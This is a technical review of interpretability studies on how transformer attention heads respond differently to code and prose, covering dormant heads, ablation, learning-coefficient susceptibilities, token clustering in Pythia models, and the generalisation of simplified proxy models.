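Guo and colleagues then searched the 1,024 heads of Llama 2-7B (32 in each of 32 layers) for heads that are dormant on one kind of text and active on another. They took text from the GitHub and Wikipedia parts of RedPajama, an open training dataset, and focused on head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero).

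This head showed an attention sink on three randomly chosen Wikipedia samples but not on three GitHub samples. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, the model's loss rose significantly on GitHub text and barely changed on Wikipedia text. They plot the two changes but don't give numbers, so it's hard to compare this head's importance with that of any other.

The attention patterns and the ablation results support each other. The small change in loss on Wikipedia could mean that other heads made up for the missing output, but the attention sink suggests that there was little output to replace. The model, head and replacement value were the same for both sources. However, zero is further from the head's normal output on GitHub text than on Wikipedia, so part of the rise in loss on GitHub might disappear under mean ablation.

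Guo and colleagues say that many heads switch between active and dormant states, and that they chose Head 25 because the conditions for its activity are easy to interpret. They show two more heads from the same layer. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia and more dormant on GitHub, the reverse of Head 25. Head 20 also switches, but with no visible difference between the two sources. Three heads out of 1,024 are too few to show how common a split between code and prose is.

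Another limit of the experiment is that "GitHub" is a source of text, while a head responds to the tokens it receives. The head in the toy model always follows the same rule, but it is active only after certain characters. Head 25 may likewise perform one fixed function, with a trigger that is common in code and rare in encyclopaedia articles.

Suppose zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.5 nats wherever its trigger occurs and has no effect elsewhere. If the trigger occurs at 10% of positions in code and 0.1% in prose, the average loss rises by 0.05 nats on code and 0.0005 nats on prose. The head looks a hundred times more important on code, although it does the same thing at every trigger.

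On that reading, the mechanism is the same in both kinds of text, but an account fitted to Wikipedia would have left the head out and so would be incomplete on GitHub. Comparing individual positions instead of whole sources would help to settle the question, because articles about programming languages contain snippets of code and source files contain comments in English. If the head is active on the snippets and inactive on the comments, it is responding to something local. If it stays active throughout a source file, including the comments, it may be using information about the whole document, though it could still be performing a single function with a broader trigger.

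### Why attention weights are a poor test of dormancy

On prose, Llama 2 and OLMo use both the first token and the first delimiter, such as a full stop, as attention sinks, while Llama 3.1 uses only the first token. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain this difference, because delimiters carry more meaning in code than in prose. Code made up about 17% of Llama 3.1's training tokens, against at most 8% for Llama 2. Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the models differ in many other ways.

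A head's output also depends on its value vectors, which attention maps don't show. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, point out that a head can spread its weight over several tokens with tiny value vectors and still add almost nothing. Conversely, the remaining weight of 0.05 in the earlier example would give an output of length about 1 if it fell on a value vector of length 20.

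They compared six scores for finding inactive heads:

- the average attention weight on the first token
- the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

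They used each score both raw and divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, giving twelve scores in all.

To check whether the heads were inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They scored the heads separately for each input, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families and recorded the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

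Selecting heads by their attention to the first token allowed 4.61% of them to be removed on average, while the best of the other scores allowed 12.18%. The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 family, where the instruction-tuned model could lose 19.54% of its heads by the best score but only 1.46% by first-token attention. The best score also allowed more heads to be removed on two other benchmarks, averaging 21.38% against 10.01% on PIQA (questions about everyday physics) and 14.45% against 6.90% on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

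The higher averages are slightly inflated, because they use the best of eleven scores for each model on each benchmark. But one score, the average output length relative to the layer, was best for 8 of the 14 models on MMLU, and first-token weight was best for 3.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that the attention-based score, the weight a head gives the first token, depends heavily on the text. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, they set the threshold on each benchmark so that it marked 15% of heads as inactive. The threshold for first-token weight was 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. A head that gives the first token only 8% of its weight hardly has a sink there. The marked heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU but often in early ones on PIQA. When they scored heads by relative output length instead, the three thresholds lay between 0.435 and 0.473,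 and the share of inactive heads in each layer was similar on all three benchmarks.

Much of the difference in first-token attention between MMLU and PIQA comes from the measurement, so looking at that alone could mislead a researcher into concluding that the model uses its layers quite differently on the two benchmarks. One likely reason is length. In a longer text, each position has more tokens to attend to, and the average weight on the first token falls. MMLU prompts with five worked examples run to about 3,000 tokens, while the PIQA prompts had no examples. Any comparison of first-token attention in code and prose should use samples of equal length.

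None of this undermines the result for head 25, since Guo and colleagues zeroed the head as well as looking at its attention. The follow-up doesn't extend that result, because it didn't compare code with prose. Its test looked at which of a few answers the model ranked first, so it could miss a head that affects the model's predictions without changing the top answer. The experiments also didn't cover longer generated text.

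### Heads that suppress copying, by subject

Differences can also appear within English prose when only the topic changes. Some attention heads make a model less likely to repeat a word from the context. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these heads work equally well for all kinds of answer in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

The researchers gave each model 10,000 prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the start of the sentence for the model to complete, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Every prompt used a fact that the model completed correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of them. When the researchers multiplied two of its heads' attention to the false answer by 10,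 that number rose to 5,274.

These heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true, so they do not specifically detect falsehoods. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence instead, strengthening the same heads made the model less accurate. GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 70% of the time at the same setting, and so did Pythia-6.9B with its own set of heads. One of the two GPT-2 heads is the copy-suppression head already known from earlier work.

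The researchers then sorted the prompts by the category of the answer and measured how much each head's output directly favoured the false answer over the true one. In GPT-2, the most influential heads varied in strength between categories, but the direction of each head's effect stayed the same. The answer's category mattered much more than the subject's.

In Pythia-6.9B, some heads varied far more. Head 18 of layer 20 favoured the true answer more strongly overall than any other head, but its effect was large for locations and languages and small for organisations. Head 5 of layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect over the dataset was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have dismissed it.

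A head's effect can differ between subjects even if its function stays the same. Campregher and colleagues decomposed the weights that determine what head 18 of layer 20 writes, and found mostly words related to places and languages. Those weights are the same on every prompt. A fixed function that acts on such words would have a large effect when the answer is a country and very little effect when it is a company.

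The claim that heads specialise more as models grow is much weaker. It is based on two models from different families, with different training data and prompts. The subject's name contained the true answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts and 29% of the Pythia prompts, so GPT-2 could more often find the answer in the prompt without recalling it. The researchers also chose some of the Pythia heads because they varied in interesting ways between categories, which makes the larger model more likely to show greater variation. They say that confirming the claim would require testing several sizes of model from one family.

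### Several mechanisms for closing parentheses

Code isn't uniform either. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models close nested function calls, using prompts that differ mainly in nesting depth. Each prompt has a comment asking the model to print a number as a string, followed by an unfinished line of Python such as "print(str(str(819", which should be completed with ")))". All seven models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so each prompt requires one choice of token.

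The researchers converted each attention head's output into logits and checked whether the correct token scored at least as high as the other three. They counted a head as accurate at a given depth if this was true for at least 70% of the prompts.

| Model | Model accuracy, three parentheses | Model accuracy, four parentheses | Heads accurate at one depth | At two depths | At three or four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
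| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 | 0 |

With one or two parentheses, every model was at least 99% accurate. Very few heads were accurate at more than two depths. In CodeLlama-7b, the exception was head 0 of layer 30, which was almost always right at all four depths, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison favours the head because it only has to rank four tokens, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary. But the head's attention pattern makes sense for the task, since the head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open.

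Rai and colleagues conclude that the models contain sound mechanisms, which work at several depths, and faulty ones, which promote wrong tokens and sometimes outweigh the sound ones. They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%, so the model already contained the information needed for the right answer.

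It's less clear that every head in the table represents a separate mechanism. At any one depth the correct token is always the same, so a head that promoted ")" on every prompt would score 100% at depth one and 0% elsewhere. Many of the heads accurate at one depth may likewise promote the same token on every prompt, without counting parentheses. The researchers found no heads that promoted a token only when it was correct, which fits this explanation.

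The best evidence that more than one set of heads can produce the right answer comes from Pythia-6.9b. Strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised its accuracy with four parentheses to about 100%. This doesn't show how much each set contributes in normal use.

An account fitted to shallow calls could therefore fail on deeper ones, even in the same programming language and template. It might include heads that are right at depth one only because they always favour ")". Rai and colleagues warn that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the strengthening works. They also didn't test the heads on prose, so CodeLlama's most reliable head may be inactive there, or it may also help close parentheses in an encyclopaedia article.

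## Measuring how each component responds to the source of the text

Guo and colleagues zeroed the Llama 2 head that is active on code, which pushed the model far from its normal state. A gentler method makes many small, random changes to a head's weights and records how much the loss rises on each kind of text. Three papers from the research organisation Timaeus develop this into a measurement that researchers can repeat for every head and many sources of text.

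### How quickly the loss rises near a trained solution

Training leaves a model with a particular setting of its weights, w*, at which the loss is low. Some small changes to w* raise the loss sharply and others hardly affect it. The local learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, summarises how much freedom the weights have. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than t. The coefficient measures how fast this volume shrinks as t gets smaller:

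λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], in the limit as t approaches 0

Suppose a model has a single weight w, the best setting is 0, and the excess loss is w². The settings with an excess loss below t lie between −√t and √t. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss doesn't depend on the weight at all, the range doesn't shrink and λ is 0. An excess loss of w⁴, which is flatter near the bottom, gives a λ of 1/4. The contributions of independent weights add up, so a hundred weights that each add their own w² term to the excess loss give a λ of 50.

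The lower λ is, the more changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting of the weights with half the excess loss, so researchers treat it as a measure of complexity.

V(t) is out of reach for a transformer, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by sampling:

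λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the perturbed models − loss at w*)

The sampler draws each perturbed setting w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the average loss per token. A larger nβ makes the sampler avoid high-loss settings more strongly, and a larger γ keeps it closer to w*. The sampler takes small steps down the gradient of the loss, with random noise added to each step.

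For the single weight with excess loss w², and with γ set to 0, the perturbed models have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ). The estimate is then 1/2, as it should be. If γ isn't 0 and the excess loss is aw², the estimate becomes

λ̂ = nβa / (2nβa + γ)

Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200. With those settings, a = 1 gives 0.12 and a = 100 gives 0.48, although the true λ is 1/2 in both cases. In practice, the estimate therefore depends on how steeply the loss rises as well as on how many weights matter. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the estimates are accurate for a transformer, but they do expect them to rank heads in the order of their true coefficients. The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, which they had no clear way to check and which is unlikely for a model partway through training.

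### Perturbing one head and measuring one source

The coefficient describes a whole model on the text it was trained on. Wang and colleagues refine it in two ways. The weight-refined version perturbs the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined version measures the loss on a different source of text, such as code, both in drawing the perturbations and in scoring them. Applying both refinements gives a coefficient for each head on each source.

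They tried this on a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. They had trained it on part of a mixed text collection, the Pile, with a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. To find out independently what each head does, they mean-ablated it, searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and sorted these by rule and by hand.

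In the names of the heads, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to its own position |
| First-layer multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Help predict common sequences, such as prepositional phrases; 0:7 also helps with brackets |
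| Second-layer multigram | 1:0 to 1:5 | Help predict sequences such as "years ago", "Associated Press" and "neither … nor"; 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, with or without gaps. Multigram heads store such sequences in their weights, whereas an induction head can continue a sequence that was not in the training data.

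The weight-refined coefficients started out similar for all heads and separated during training. When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves, the groups matched the types in the table. This match is less striking because each layer had only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. In the second layer, heads that stored more sequences ended with higher coefficients, and heads that followed a simple rule, such as the induction heads, ended with lower ones. This fits the interpretation of λ as a measure of complexity, since a long list of phrases takes more information to write down than a copying rule.

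### Two induction heads that differ on code

Wang and colleagues expected multigram heads to have a lower coefficient on code than on the full mix, because many common English sequences are rare in code. They expected induction heads to have a higher one, because code repeats its syntax and variable names.

Both expectations held on a dataset of GitHub code. Perturbing the second-layer multigram heads affected the loss on this code much less than perturbing the induction heads did. The order was largely the reverse on the full mix.

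At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on the full mix, but on code the coefficient of 1:6 was clearly higher than that of 1:7. To investigate this difference, the researchers ablated each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. The examples for 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters. Head 1:7 had also formed several thousand training steps before 1:6.

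These results come from plotted curves and chosen examples, and the paper gives no numbers for the gap. The same architecture also doesn't always produce this division of labour. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way from different random starting points, and two of the four models had only one induction head, which presumably continues repeated sequences in both prose and code.

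The researchers computed the data-refined coefficient of the whole model throughout training for children's stories, Wikipedia text, abstracts from several sciences, other human languages and programming languages. Every source except the programming languages gave roughly the same curve as the Pile, shifted up or down, so by this measure the main difference was between code and everything else.

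In another experiment, the researchers cut off the information that head 1:5, which closes brackets, receives from the first-layer multigram heads. The head then performed worse on sentences with nested brackets, but by the end of training the intervention had little effect on sentences without nesting. An account of 1:5 based only on brackets without nesting would therefore leave out the first-layer heads.

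### Tilting the training mix

A model trained on the Pile is at best near a minimum of the loss on the Pile. It may not be near a minimum of the loss on code alone, so some perturbations might improve its predictions of code. The code-refined coefficient would then lose its clear meaning. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask what would happen if the training mix shifted slightly towards one source, rather than switching to it entirely.

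Call the training distribution q and the source q′. The tilted mix is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

The researchers measure a head by φ, the amount by which the loss on the original mix rises when they perturb that head alone. The susceptibility of the head to the source is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

The angle brackets stand for an average over perturbations, L is the loss on the mix, and L′ is the loss on the source.

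The covariance comes from how the sampler weights perturbations. Tilting the mix changes the loss from L to L + h(L′ − L). This multiplies the probability of each perturbation by exp(−nβh(L′ − L)), up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Perturbations that raise the loss more on the source than on the mix become rarer. If those perturbations also have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Its rate of change is −nβ times the covariance of φ and L′ − L, and the factor nβ cancels. A researcher can therefore compute χ from perturbations of the existing model, without training a new one on a tilted mix.

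For example, a head might have two equally likely perturbations. The first raises the loss on the mix by 0.1 and leaves the loss on code 0.05 above that on the mix. The second raises the loss on the mix by 0.3 and leaves the loss on code 0.25 above it. The product of the increase on the mix and the gap between code and the mix averages 0.04, and the product of their averages is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the covariance is 0.01 and χ is −0.01. χ is negative because the perturbation that raises the loss on the mix more also leaves the larger gap.

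If the source has the same distribution as the mix, L′ equals L for every perturbation, so χ is 0. It is also 0 if L′ is higher than L by a fixed amount. A source that is harder to predict therefore doesn't produce a nonzero susceptibility unless the perturbations affect its loss differently from the mix's. This removes one of the simplest ways a change of measurement can look like a difference between kinds of text.

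### How the heads responded to parts of the Pile

Baker and colleagues applied this to the same two-layer model, using thirteen subsets of the Pile and the GitHub dataset from the earlier work. The subsets include web pages, patents, court opinions, Wikipedia articles, emails and mathematics problems. Each tilted mix contained 10% of the chosen source.

General web pages, which make up about 18% of the Pile, gave susceptibilities close to zero for every head, as the definition would lead one to expect for a source that resembles the whole dataset. A head's susceptibility to a source is the average of its susceptibilities to each token in context, and for web pages large positive and negative values nearly cancel. For head 0:0, the positive values in a sample of web text add up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095. In a sample of GitHub code, they add up to 171,561 and −145,342, so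 the net total is about thirteen times as large in magnitude.

The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation across sources and stages of training. In the first component, which accounted for 86% of the variance, all the heads varied in the same direction. In the second, with 11%, the previous-token head 0:1 and the second-layer multigram heads varied in opposite directions. The third, with under 2%, distinguished the two induction heads from the other second-layer heads. Most of the response to a change of source was therefore shared by all the heads, and a much smaller part differed between types of head.

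The same analysis on individual tokens concentrated even more of the variance in the first component. In the second layer, the first component accounted for 99.14% of the variance and the second for 0.39%. The second component is still the more interesting one because, across the two layers, it separated the five heads of the model's induction circuit (the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head) from all the multigram heads. This separation appeared in all four training runs. The signs suggest that, on repeated sequences, the induction circuit raises the probability of the repeated token while the multigram heads lower it.

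Baker and colleagues associate the first component with word boundaries, because word endings fall on one side of it and word beginnings and spaces on the other. Part of the component's size may come from how they compute the susceptibility. Their formula takes one average over perturbations of all the model's weights and the others over perturbations of the head alone. The result is a plain covariance plus a term that depends on how the whole model responds to the token. That term differs between heads only in scale, so it would tend to make all the heads look alike.

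### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

The susceptibilities of a token in context, one for each head, form a profile of how the model responds to that token. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed these profiles for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, using 60,000 tokens in context from each of thirteen Pile subsets, or 780,000 in all.

They first removed the part of each profile common to all heads. They then linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar profiles and searched for clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to the rest. The search discards the dense mass of points in the middle and keeps the clusters around it. It found 510 clusters, and the largest one they illustrate contains 7,071 prepositions.

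Many clusters belong to a particular kind of text. There are clusters for the names of HTML tags, for the variable at the start of an equation, and for the numbers that follow an exponent sign. The same token also appears in different clusters according to its use:

- An asterisk that means multiplication is separate from one that marks emphasis in Markdown.
- An opening parenthesis in a function call is separate from one that introduces an option in a multiple-choice question.
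- A dollar sign that begins a LaTeX formula is separate from one that ends it.

Other clusters bring different tokens together because they play the same part, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The researchers also examined 30 random clusters in more detail, and in most of these a single theme described over 90% of the tokens.

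To see whether another method finds similar structure, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). The features came from Pythia-70M, because features for the 14M model weren't available, so some clusters may lack a match only because the models differ. The two methods also divide text differently. A token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several features, and its cluster may reflect a pattern that none of the strongest features captures.

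The agreement suggests that the clusters reflect real regularities in the text that both models respond to. It is weaker evidence about how the models work, because any method that separates tokens by their use would find some of the same groups.

### Small models and noisy samples

The most detailed results come from models with 3 million and 14 million parameters. Gordon and colleagues checked whether the clusters from the 14M model were still clusters in larger Pythia models, by recomputing the profiles and counting the links out of each cluster. In every model they tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters were clearly better separated than random sets of tokens. But when they searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. The larger models may respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the groups, or the sampling may be less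 accurate when there are more weights to perturb. The cluster count therefore can't show whether large models divide text more finely than small ones.

Cost isn't the main obstacle at this scale. Baker and colleagues put it at about $2,000 for all the heads of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for those of Pythia-1.4B, covering one stage of training for each model.

Sampling error is a more serious problem. Successive perturbations resemble one another, so a few hundred of them contain less information than the same number of independent draws. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. They repeated their token analysis on ten different samples of text and got stable results, which rules out an accident in the choice of tokens but doesn't test the sampling of the weights.

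Wang and colleagues found that, at the end of training, resample ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the weight-refined coefficient did. For individual tokens, however, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility and the change in loss when they zeroed the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation gives little independent support for what they infer from single tokens.

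### More frequent use or a different computation

As with the Llama 2 head, a head may matter more on code only because its trigger is more common there. In theory, frequency alone doesn't affect the learning coefficient λ, because multiplying the excess loss by ten makes V(t) smaller but doesn't change how fast it shrinks in the limit.

The estimate doesn't have this property. Suppose a head performs one function, and its trigger is ten times as common in code as in prose. Perturbing one of its weights by w might increase the loss by w² on prose and 10w² on code. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the estimate is 0.12 on prose and 0.38 on code, although λ is 1/2 on both. So a head's code-refined estimate can be much higher than its estimate on prose even if the head performs the same function on both.

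This weakens the case that 1:6 computes something different from 1:7. Both heads continue earlier sequences, but the examples suggest that they do so in different contexts. If the contexts in which 1:6 does this are more common in code, that would explain the measured gap even though both heads use the same mechanism.

The susceptibility to a source has a related limit. By definition, it is the average of the susceptibilities of individual tokens in context, which depend only on the model and the original mix. The source affects the average only through how often it contains each token in each context. A large susceptibility to GitHub code therefore shows that the code contains many tokens to which the head responds strongly. The individual token susceptibilities are needed to tell whether the head treats those tokens differently.

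Baker and colleagues examined the previous-token head 0:1, which stood out from the other heads on GitHub code but not on court opinions or Hacker News discussions. In a sample of about 163,000 tokens of code, its negative susceptibilities added up to 60,000 more than those of head 0:0. Spaces contributed the most to this difference, about 17,000. The sample contained 43,000 spaces, with an average susceptibility of −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. Baker and colleagues conclude that a main reason for the head's unusual response is that it is more sensitive to spaces and that code has more of them.

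That conclusion fits Hacker News, which has 16,000 spaces, better than it fits the court opinions, which have 32,000. If a space had the same average effect in legal text as in code, spaces would add about 13,000 to the difference in legal text, only about 4,000 less than in code. That gap seems too small to explain why the head stands out on one source and not the other, so the rest probably depends on other tokens or on where the spaces occur.

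The clusters in Pythia-14M allow a closer comparison because they group tokens by the model's response rather than by source. Closing quotation marks in ordinary prose fall mostly into different clusters from quotation marks in code and HTML. Yet one cluster contains both underscores that mark emphasis in prose and underscores in the names of Python functions. Gordon and colleagues take the separation of identical tokens as a sign of distinct computational mechanisms. The separation suggests that the heads contribute differently to the two predictions, but a further test, such as patching, would be needed to show what the heads compute.

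The most direct evidence on whether a head responds to the file or to the words near it concerns head 0:0 of the two-layer model and the token "to". In scientific papers, Baker and colleagues found two groups of values, positive for the ordinary English word and negative for the LaTeX command that draws an arrow. They also found two groups in GitHub code, where the positive one again consisted of ordinary English sentences. Here the response followed the local use of the word, even when the English appeared in a source file. The evidence covers only one head and one token in a very small model, but it compares the same use of a word across two sources, which an average over each source can't do.

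## Simplified models tested on deeper brackets and unfamiliar code

Baker and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce a large table of measurements to a few main patterns. Researchers often simplify a model's activations in a similar way before trying to explain them. An attention head may compare keys and queries of 64 or 128 numbers each, which is too many to plot. If a few dimensions contain most of the variation, researchers plot those and describe the mechanism they see.

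That description is of a simplified version of the model, and it is true of the original only if the two behave alike, including on inputs that nobody plotted. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by building simplified versions and running them on new inputs.

### Three ways to simplify a head

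Friedman and colleagues changed only how a head decides where to attend, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They tried three simplifications:

- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, kept the first few directions, and removed the others from every key and query.
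- **Clustering** sorts the keys and the queries into groups. The researchers replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention** gives all of a head's attention to the position with the highest score.

Each simplified model, or proxy, makes its own predictions, so the researchers could count how often these matched the original model's. Unlike the faithfulness tests described earlier, this method keeps every component but simplifies one of them.

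### Balanced brackets

The first test used Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly balanced brackets, such as "([]{})" but not "([)]". The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. They scored the models on closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket.

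A person can write down an algorithm that solves this task in two layers. After "([]{}", it works as follows:

1. The first head averages over the string so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The sum here is 1, so the average is 1/5.
2. The MLP block converts this into a vector that represents the current depth, 1.
3. The second head attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. The depths so far are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the model predicts ")".

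The trained models seemed to do something similar. In plots of the second head's keys and queries, a vector's direction reflected the depth and its length reflected the position. Another prominent direction reflected whether the depth was odd or even.

The researchers then compared the models with their proxies on three kinds of string. Strings with a seen structure had the same sequence of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. Strings with an unseen structure had a new sequence. The third kind came from a language with brackets nested up to 20 deep.

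| Test strings | Original model | SVD and clustering proxies | One-hot proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Perfect accuracy | Close agreement (nearly 100% with only four SVD dimensions) | Close agreement |
| Unseen structure | Nearly perfect accuracy | Clearly lower agreement | Close agreement |
| Greater depth | About 75% accuracy | Lower agreement | Lower agreement, with slightly better accuracy than the original |

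A researcher who tested the four-dimensional proxy only on seen structures would have concluded that four dimensions explain the head. The proxy would then have wrongly predicted that the model fails on new structures. Strings with seen structures were also much shorter, at most 30 tokens, but length probably doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared on unseen structures of up to 32 tokens.

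On unseen structures, the SVD proxy often attended to a position too early in the string, nearly always an even distance from the position the original model attended to. This suggests that the proxy kept the distinction between odd and even depths but represented exact depth less precisely. On the deeper strings, an eight-dimensional proxy often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

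Discarding the same small amount from a model can leave its answer unchanged on one string but make it wrong on another. Suppose a head has to choose between two open brackets. On a short string, the directions that the proxy keeps put the correct bracket ahead by 3 and the discarded directions add 0.5 to that lead, so the proxy still chooses correctly. On a deep string, the kept directions put the wrong bracket ahead by 0.3, while the discarded ones again favour the correct bracket by 0.5. The original chooses correctly by a margin of 0.2, but the proxy chooses the wrong bracket.

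### Why fitting on more data may not close the gap

Friedman and colleagues fitted the SVD directions and the clusters to training strings, which never went deeper than 10. They expect that including deeper strings in the fit would help in some cases. But SVD keeps the directions with the most variation, and a feature that varies little can still matter. For example, a feature that is rare in the training data may be only weakly represented, so SVD could drop it even if the sample contained it.

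One-hot attention is the more informative case because it isn't fitted to any data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) say in the abstract of their paper's first version that their finding holds even for simplifications that don't directly depend on the training distribution. The one-hot proxy matched the original model on seen and unseen structures, and differed from it only on the deeper strings.

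The proxy can outperform the original model on deeper strings because it discards all attention except the largest weight. When a head puts 0.99 of its attention on one bracket, discarding the rest changes almost nothing. On a deeper string, the head might put 0.4 on the right bracket, a "(", and 0.3 on each of two "[" brackets. If all three affect the output equally per unit of attention, the two "[" brackets together outweigh the "(" and the original predicts "]". The proxy attends only to the "(" and correctly predicts ")". Friedman and colleagues found that the proxy's advantage was greatest at high depths and where the original gave the right bracket its highest weight.

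Even when a simplification is independent of the data, its error can still depend on the input. The one-hot account left out the attention on other brackets, and this omission hardly mattered until the strings got deeper.

These gaps seem to arise mostly because the accounts are incomplete. The original model seems to keep matching brackets at depths beyond 10 because the vectors for deeper levels lie roughly where the pattern at shallower levels suggests. Those vectors also lie closer together, which would explain why the model starts to confuse them. Friedman and colleagues admit they couldn't have predicted these positions in advance, since they hadn't worked out how the lower layers compute them.

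### From Java to other programming languages

The second experiment used real code. Friedman and colleagues trained transformers with four layers of four heads to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions, none with brackets nested more than three deep. They tested the models on:

- new Java functions of the same depth
- Java functions with deeper nesting
- JavaScript, PHP and Go functions with brackets nested no more than three deep

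They simplified one head at a time with SVD and measured agreement on characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on the unfamiliar languages, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

More deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap, unlike the more deeply nested Dyck strings. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text in human-written code often makes the type of a closing bracket clear, so a model depends less on matching it precisely. When they removed such clues by randomising the bracket types and adding more types, the gap for closing brackets grew somewhat.

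The gaps were largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. They were smaller for whitespace and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from the last few characters.

One head, whose attention pattern looks like that of an induction head, stood out on repeated names. A proxy that kept 16 of its 64 dimensions agreed with the full model on 75% of characters in those names in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The full model was right on all of these characters, so a 16-dimensional account would underestimate how well the head's copying carries over to new languages. Redwood's simple account of induction on web text had a similar weakness, since most of its error also came from how the heads choose where to attend.

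The breakdown by character type is less precise for languages other than Java, because Friedman and colleagues used Java's list of reserved words for all of them. In JavaScript, for example, the word "function" counts as a new or repeated name.

In the Java experiment, the models had not been trained on PHP, Go or JavaScript, so these languages were new to the models as well as to their proxies. Llama 2 was trained on both GitHub and Wikipedia, so a difference between them in that model is a difference between two familiar kinds of text.

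The researchers also trained models to turn commands such as "turn thrice" into "TURN TURN TURN". They found no visible gap between the original and simplified models when the test used a familiar verb in new combinations. There was a small gap when the test required longer outputs. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps, but nobody has shown this for a large model trained on many kinds of text.

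### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Friedman and colleagues asked whether an account fitted to familiar inputs reproduces a model's behaviour on new ones. Later work has made this a goal for interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model whose choice of gender might depend on gender itself or on profession as a stand-in. Both explanations can be reproducible, and we can choose between them only by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

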